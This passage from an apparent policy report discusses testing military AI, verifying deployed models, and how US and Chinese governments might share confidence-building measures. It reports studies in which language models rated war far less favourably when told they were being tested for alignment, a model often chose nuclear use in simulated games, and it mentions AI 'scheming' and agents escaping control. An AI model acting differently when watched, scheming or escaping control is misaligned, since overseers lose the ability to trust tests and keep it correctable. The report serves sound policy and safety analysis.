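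GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, with very different results. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If GPT-5.2 had used one on 2% of turns, independently each time, a game of 16 turns would have included nuclear use about 28% of the time. The actual figure was 64%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setup, since the model competed to win in one study and gave a single recommendation in the other. A government's assurance that its model rarely recommends nuclear use therefore tells a rival very little unless the government also explains how it tested the model.

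### How many trials would be enough

Suppose a military tests the ship-report system in 300 realistic trials and sees no failures. If the system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. For small failure rates, the answer is close to:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ *n*

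With 300 trials, the result is 1%. Testers can then say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A system that makes no errors in 300 trials could still have an error rate of about 1%. An office that processes 1,000 ship reports a month could then receive about ten false ones. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high in a crisis, because a system that made 1,000 independent decisions at that rate would have an almost 10% chance of failing at least once.

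Running 30,000 trials is easy for a chatbot and practically impossible for a warship. But the calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and neither assumption holds in rare crises.

Asking the same question many times does not produce many independent trials, so Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario, not the response, as the unit of analysis. If a system passed all 76 of their escalation scenarios, the rule would support an estimated failure rate below about 4% for scenarios of that kind, however often testers repeated each one. Testers still need to repeat scenarios, because an answer that appears 10% of the time has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs.

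No one can draw a representative sample of nuclear crises either. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train an early-warning system on simulated ones. Testers face the same shortage. If the simulation leaves out something important, the system can pass every test and still fail in the first real attack. An enemy may also try to hack or deceive the system, and would look for the conditions the testers missed.

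A good test record can even add to the danger. Horowitz describes periods when people trust a technology more than its performance justifies and become less likely to catch its errors. Officers who hear "300 trials, no failures" may stop checking the ship reports, although that result is consistent with several mistakes a month.

Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model judged 32 scenarios 10 times with and 10 times without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." Across 12,800 judgments, adding the sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for all 20 models.

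The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. This was the probability of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties for 12 of the 20 when it was included. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and the sentence was unusually direct. Still, a military that tests a system under such a label may be measuring behavior that its officers will never see in use.

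### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even a flawless test would leave a rival unsure which model the armed forces use. After the test, the armed forces could retrain the model, change its instructions or connect it to new data, and the rival would see no difference from outside. Commercial models raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Chupilkin recorded the model and provider behind every answer because companies can change a model without notice. A foreign government could not keep such a record on a classified network.

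A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if any part of the model's file changes. After an incident, inspectors could use it to confirm that a preserved copy is the tested version. The fingerprint would not show whether that copy was running during the incident.

To find out, they would need access to the military's computers or reports from tamper-resistant hardware. Bucknall and colleagues say such methods are still at an early stage and warn that a state helping to develop one could hide a back door in it and later fake compliance. Developing the tools in public, and paying people who find flaws, would make such a back door harder to hide.

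Knowing a model's version is not enough to predict how it will behave. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. Shared tests can show that a rival takes care with its system, but they cannot guarantee how that system will behave.

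### A joint arrangement

The two communities could still run the same test without opening their systems to each other. Protocols are a promising place to start, because Bucknall and colleagues judge that codifying what both sides already know carries less risk than joint evaluations. Jensen's team has published its scenarios, prompts and responses, so neither government would have to hand over a secret to begin. The arrangement could have four steps:

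1. Experts from both countries agree on a set of crisis scenarios and on how to run them. The rules would require repeated runs and shuffled options, and versions with and without a deadline or a notice that this is a test.
2. Developers run the scenarios on their general models and report the results to their own governments.
3. Each military runs them on its complete system, with the instructions and documents its officers use.
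4. The governments tell each other who approved the test, how many scenarios it covered, and whether the system met a standard set in advance. They keep the individual failures secret.

Developers can train a model on published scenarios and raise its score without improving its judgment elsewhere. Each military would therefore also need a private set of scenarios, and could report whether the model scored similarly on both sets.

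The exchanged reports would also need an expiry date. Most testing measures in the two catalogs have no deadline or triggering event, and a rival cannot see when a military changes its model. The governments could agree that every report expires after six months, or as soon as the sender changes the model or its instructions. If six months passed without a new report, the other side would know not to rely on the old one.

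## How to decide between one catalog and two

Governments could link their hotlines and share test methods without merging the catalogs that list these measures. Merging them would affect who has to approve a change and what happens to the rest of the combined catalog when one part has problems.

### Three arrangements on paper

A combined catalog would list each measure once, in a single document. Its entry on incidents, for example, would cover both a drone that strays across a border and a software agent that escapes from a laboratory. Each government would need to put one office in charge of the catalog. China's Foreign Ministry already has a department that handles both AI and arms control. In Washington, the National Security Council would probably have to lead, because the Pentagon, the State Department and the Treasury are all involved. Companies could advise but could not sign for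 their governments.

With a shared core, the catalogs would stay separate but both would refer to a short common text, which might contain definitions, a form for incident messages and a calendar of joint exercises. The defense ministry would own the military catalog, and a civilian ministry would own the frontier catalog and consult developers about it. Either ministry could change its own catalog alone, but both would have to approve changes to the core.

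Linked catalogs would share no measures. Each would name a contact point, and a one- or two-page protocol would set out which messages the contact points must pass to each other and how fast.

| | Combined catalog | Shared core | Linked catalogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | One | A core and two catalogs | Two catalogs and a short protocol |
| Owner in each country | One lead office | Each ministry owns its catalog; both own the core | Each ministry owns its catalog; the heads of the contact points own the protocol |
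| Who approves a change | Every office involved | Both ministries for the core, one for the rest | One ministry |
| If military talks stop | The whole list may stop | The frontier catalog continues, perhaps with part of the core | The frontier catalog continues, but forwarded messages may go unanswered |

The Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has tried something like linked catalogs on a small scale. Each team needed to know what the other meant by common AI terms, so they wrote parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the two sides still had no agreed common glossary in October 2025. Parallel lists let each team publish without waiting for the other, but readers have to work out where the definitions differ.

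### The case for combining

The main argument for a combined catalog is that soldiers and civilians increasingly use the same models. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can adapt one base model to jobs as different as summarizing intelligence, selecting targets and automating cyber operations. A flaw in the base model may affect any of these uses. With two catalogs, a developer might report the flaw to a civilian office, and the officers who use the model to select targets might never hear of it.

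Some dangers that researchers first studied in frontier models now worry military analysts too. CNAS (March 2026) describes "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its users' aims, as a new kind of insider threat that armed forces need new methods to detect. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* cites preliminary evidence that frontier models have given overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations.

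Separate mandates also leave gaps. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute limited its work on misuse to non-state actors who might acquire unconventional weapons. Shoker and colleagues thought nobody should expect such institutes to set norms for how armed forces treat each other, which is a sensible limit for a civilian body. But if an institute found that a model gives more aggressive advice under a deadline, the finding would fall outside that kind of misuse work, even though it would matter to every military headquarters that uses the model.

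It can also be hard to tell from outside which catalog applies. In his response to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, an American participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, describes a "double-distinguishability problem". Software with military uses, such as tools for cyberattacks, is likely to be on both military and civilian networks. Even when a drone or satellite plainly belongs to the armed forces, an observer can hardly tell whether it contains AI.

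A single event can also belong to both fields. In Sisson's model of a crisis, the cause may be a technical failure or a government's decision, but the other state sees only what the machine does and the damage that follows. Just Security warns that AI agents carrying out cyber operations for a government could escape its control and cause a direct military confrontation. This would be both a loss of control, which the frontier catalogs address, and an apparent attack by one state on another. American plans for September 2026 split the subject awkwardly. Washington intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks when the presidents met, while Bessent was to lead a separate dialogue on AI safety, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

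These are good reasons for common definitions and for passing information between offices, but weaker reasons for a single document. If a rule required the civilian office to forward reports of serious flaws to the defense ministry, the officers selecting targets would hear about those flaws even if the catalogs stayed separate.

### The case for keeping them apart

A combined catalog could let a military dispute stop civilian work. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant who responds to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, thinks it is easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than on military or economic matters. Both countries want to keep dangerous capabilities away from third parties, and neither has to restrain its own AI development to do so. If this work were in the same document as rules for warships, a confrontation at sea could interrupt it.

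This argument has some historical support. Shoker and colleagues note that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine, under a Cold War arrangement. That narrow measure had its own channel and survived a collapse in relations. But separation does not guarantee progress. The first official US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantial. Zheng blames differing views of the threat, differing policies and the US political transition, not a military quarrel.

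Companies complicate a combined catalog because they cannot speak for states and sometimes disagree with them. Shoker and colleagues want frontier developers to help design CBMs, but in early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disagreed about fully autonomous weapons. Soon afterward, a Chinese Defense Ministry spokesperson who was asked about reports that Washington had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI said that all such weapons must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). If Anthropic and the Pentagon had both been parties to one catalog, Beijing would have heard two American positions on the same measure. Under a separate frontier catalog, a company would promise only what it controls, such as how it tests its models.

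Military and frontier-model work also involve different secrets. Kahl warns that the openness needed to build confidence can expose weaknesses, or seem to, and that fear of espionage may keep one or both sides away. The fear is reasonable. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, defended AI talks in July 2026 partly because they help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read this would probably want to keep military details out of talks about frontier models.

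A catalog that covers everything may also become vague. Horowitz and Scharre feared that a broad code of conduct would take momentum away from specific measures, and the phrase "human control" shows how this could happen. An air force can take it to mean that a person approves each use of a weapon, while a developer can take it to mean that a model does not escape or resist correction. China's account of the September 2026 summit, which Lonergan quotes, affirms that "AI must be kept under human control." An officer and an engineer can both agree with that sentence, but it doesn't specify what either has to do.

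Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue know both fields, but the two essay collections contain separate lists. Kahl lists eight steps, all military, including notice of exercises with drone swarms, human approval for any use of weapons when forces meet in peacetime, and ways to check that a message on an official channel is not an AI forgery. He wants the two countries to explore "in parallel" cooperation on the risk of losing control of frontier models. Chan, whose essay builds on remarks by Kahl, lists three steps: common limits on what models may produce, shared information about people who try to misuse them, and emergency lines between governments.

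Only emergency communication appears in both lists. Counting by function, as for the founding catalogs, gives an overlap of 1 ÷ (8 + 3 − 1), or 10%. This could form a small shared core, but there is little else to combine.

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026 the dialogue also gave rise to a list that does mix the two families. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses of AI in national security, by Sisson and by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Baptista and Chen report these proposals:

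- Only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure (Sisson).
- Red lines should stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and there should be protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and health care (Jiang).
- The two countries should agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" (Jiang).
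- Their armed forces should have a dedicated hotline for AI incidents (Jiang).

The rule on nuclear weapons could have come from the 2021 military catalog. Protection for banks and hospitals is closer to the frontier catalogs, which also cover attacks by criminals. The hotline would connect armed forces, but an officer could use it to say that an AI operation was unauthorized or still under investigation, and the AI involved might be a commercial model. However, all the proposals assign tasks to governments and none to developers. The list therefore leaves out the hardest part of a combined catalog, dividing duties between states and companies.

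Jiang's other work also connects military AI with commercial models. A policy brief by Jiang (2026) argues that AI further complicates the entanglement of space, cyber and nuclear systems, and cites a report by Anthropic on the weakness of traditional cyber defenses. Yang (2026) interviewed Jiang for China Daily in March 2026, in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* ("Jiang Tianjiao on Anthropic and the risks and governance of military AI"). Jiang said language models were not yet predictable, stable or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons. Asked about the dispute over Claude, Jiang used the limits of a commercial product to argue for international red lines on military AI, which states would have to agree on.

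Sisson's rule would restrict who can start an attack, so a human commander could still order one on a power grid. Jiang's protections for infrastructure might forbid even that attack, depending on how the governments worded them.

They also address different accidents. Sisson's involves a system that attacks without its government's approval. In Jiang's example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. This can happen without any malfunction, and Sisson's rule might not prevent it, because the first country would say that it had only defended itself.

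Jiang's hotline is meant for such a case, but it may be too slow. Baptista and Chen quote Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Automated systems could exchange many attacks in that time. A rule requiring defensive systems to pause before striking back would not depend on anyone answering a call.

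The shared definition may be the hardest of Jiang's proposals to negotiate. Jiang wants it because both governments could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. But Modern Diplomacy found that the Chinese side had begun to spell out "meaningful human control", while the American side did not use the term. Sisson's rule needs less shared vocabulary, although someone would still have to decide whether a commander who approves a whole cyber campaign has started every attack in it.

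### Four tests for a shared measure

Governments do not have to choose one arrangement for every measure. They can put each measure through four tests:

1. Can the same people or institutions carry it out in both fields?
2. Does the same event make it due?
3. Can both sides disclose what it requires without giving away military or trade secrets?
4. If cooperation fails in one field, can the measure continue in the other?

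A measure that passes all four tests belongs in a shared core. One that fails the first two should stay in its own catalog, because a joint entry would put two different measures under one name. If the results are mixed, the two fields can share a method or a definition and keep separate versions of the measure.

#### Marking autonomous systems

Armed forces would mark their own craft when they deploy them near foreign forces, whereas companies watermark what their models produce, so both the actor and the event differ.

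Marking also fails the secrecy test, because a truthful light would reveal to a rival how much a drone can do without a human. Kahl's account suggests the rival could not learn this by looking at the drone. Marking passes the fourth test, because a navy's use of a false light would not give anyone a reason to stop watermarking pictures.

Marking should therefore stay in the military catalog. The shared core could still define autonomy, a step Shoker and colleagues suggest as an early CBM for military use.

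#### Human control of nuclear launch

Only nuclear-armed states can make this promise, and no civilian event resembles a decision to launch. The promise itself reveals no secrets, although proof that a state was keeping it might.

It fails the fourth test. The sentence on nuclear use in the American draft declaration of 2023 made some states reluctant to support a text that was mostly about other things. Combining the catalogs could also weaken agreement on nuclear use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Nuclear states would put that consensus at risk by tying it to arguments about commercial models.

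The promise should stand alone. CNAS (May 2026) recommends moving US–China discussions of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts, which would suit a measure with its own forum. A link to the frontier catalog would still be useful because, as RSIS notes, the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi does not cover the rest of nuclear command. Baptista and Chen cite Lora Saalman of SIPRI, who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. If any of those systems used a commercial model, the people responsible for them would need to hear about the model's flaws from its developer.

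#### Collaborative red-teaming

The answer here depends on what the participants test. If they test a general model that anyone can download, officers and civilian researchers could work in the same session, and the release of a new version could trigger the next one. If they test a system already in military use, only people with clearance could take part, and they would have to repeat the tests whenever the armed forces changed the system's instructions.

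Red-teaming also poses different secrecy risks for companies and militaries. Shoker and colleagues argue that it shows what a model does with little risk of revealing how the developer built it. This protects a company's trade secrets, but a military would still reveal how its system behaves under pressure, which is what an enemy wants to know.

The measure can pass the fourth test if the two kinds of session have separate hosts and budgets, so that canceling a military visit does not end the civilian work. Shoker and colleagues compare private red-teaming between states to diplomatic war games, and suggest exchanging the testers' prompts once there is enough trust. They also note that the Pentagon and NIST, the US standards agency, have built a common cyber security framework, so military and civilian offices can evidently agree on methods, at least within one country. The shared core should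 therefore contain the methods and perhaps a yearly session on a public model, while tests of military systems stay in the military catalog.

#### Table-top exercises

The same group of officials and outside experts can play through a military crisis, a civilian one, or one that is both. If the governments fix a date each year, the exercise doesn't need an event to trigger it. Because the crisis is invented, nobody needs to use real capabilities, although officials who answer too candidly could reveal real plans. That risk is lower with retired officers and researchers.

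Exercises are also the easiest measure to continue when other contacts break down. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has met since 2019, even though official military talks between the United States and China stopped for a time and resumed only after their presidents met in November 2023.

There is already some agreement on the idea. In the paper on military AI, Sun Chenghao recommends joint crisis simulations, and in the paper on criminals and terrorists, Qi Haotian recommends joint discussions of scenarios in Track II talks. Both the simulations and the discussions could use a case that Chan describes, in which attackers make a cyberattack on one country seem to come from the other. If the target were the power supply of a naval base, the players would need to include a military officer, a civilian cyber official and an engineer from the company whose model the attackers used. The exercise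 would show who first discovers the deception and whom that person calls.

| Measure | Same actor | Same event | Secrets safe | Survives failure in the other field | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking autonomous systems | No | No | No | Yes | Military catalog; share only definitions |
| Human control of nuclear launch | No | No | Yes, for the promise alone | No | Its own forum, with a link for reports of model flaws |
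| Collaborative red-teaming | Partly | Partly | Only for public models | Yes, with separate sessions | Share methods and sessions on public models |
| Table-top exercises | Yes | Yes, with a fixed date | Mostly | Yes | Shared core |

### Which arrangement fits

For the United States and China, these verdicts favor two catalogs with a small shared core of the definitions, the incident message form, the red-teaming methods and the exercises. The two governments could start with linked contact points, which require the least agreement, and add the core once both sides have used the links. Close allies that already share military secrets and have similar rules for their companies could consider a combined catalog, because they would find the third and fourth tests much easier to pass.

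The yearly exercise would also help governments decide what to add to the core. Suppose the players repeatedly lose time because the military and civilian teams have different thresholds for reporting an escaped agent. The ministries could then write a common threshold, try it in the next exercise, and add it to the core if it works. If the new threshold leads the military team to withhold information, they could drop it without reopening either catalog.
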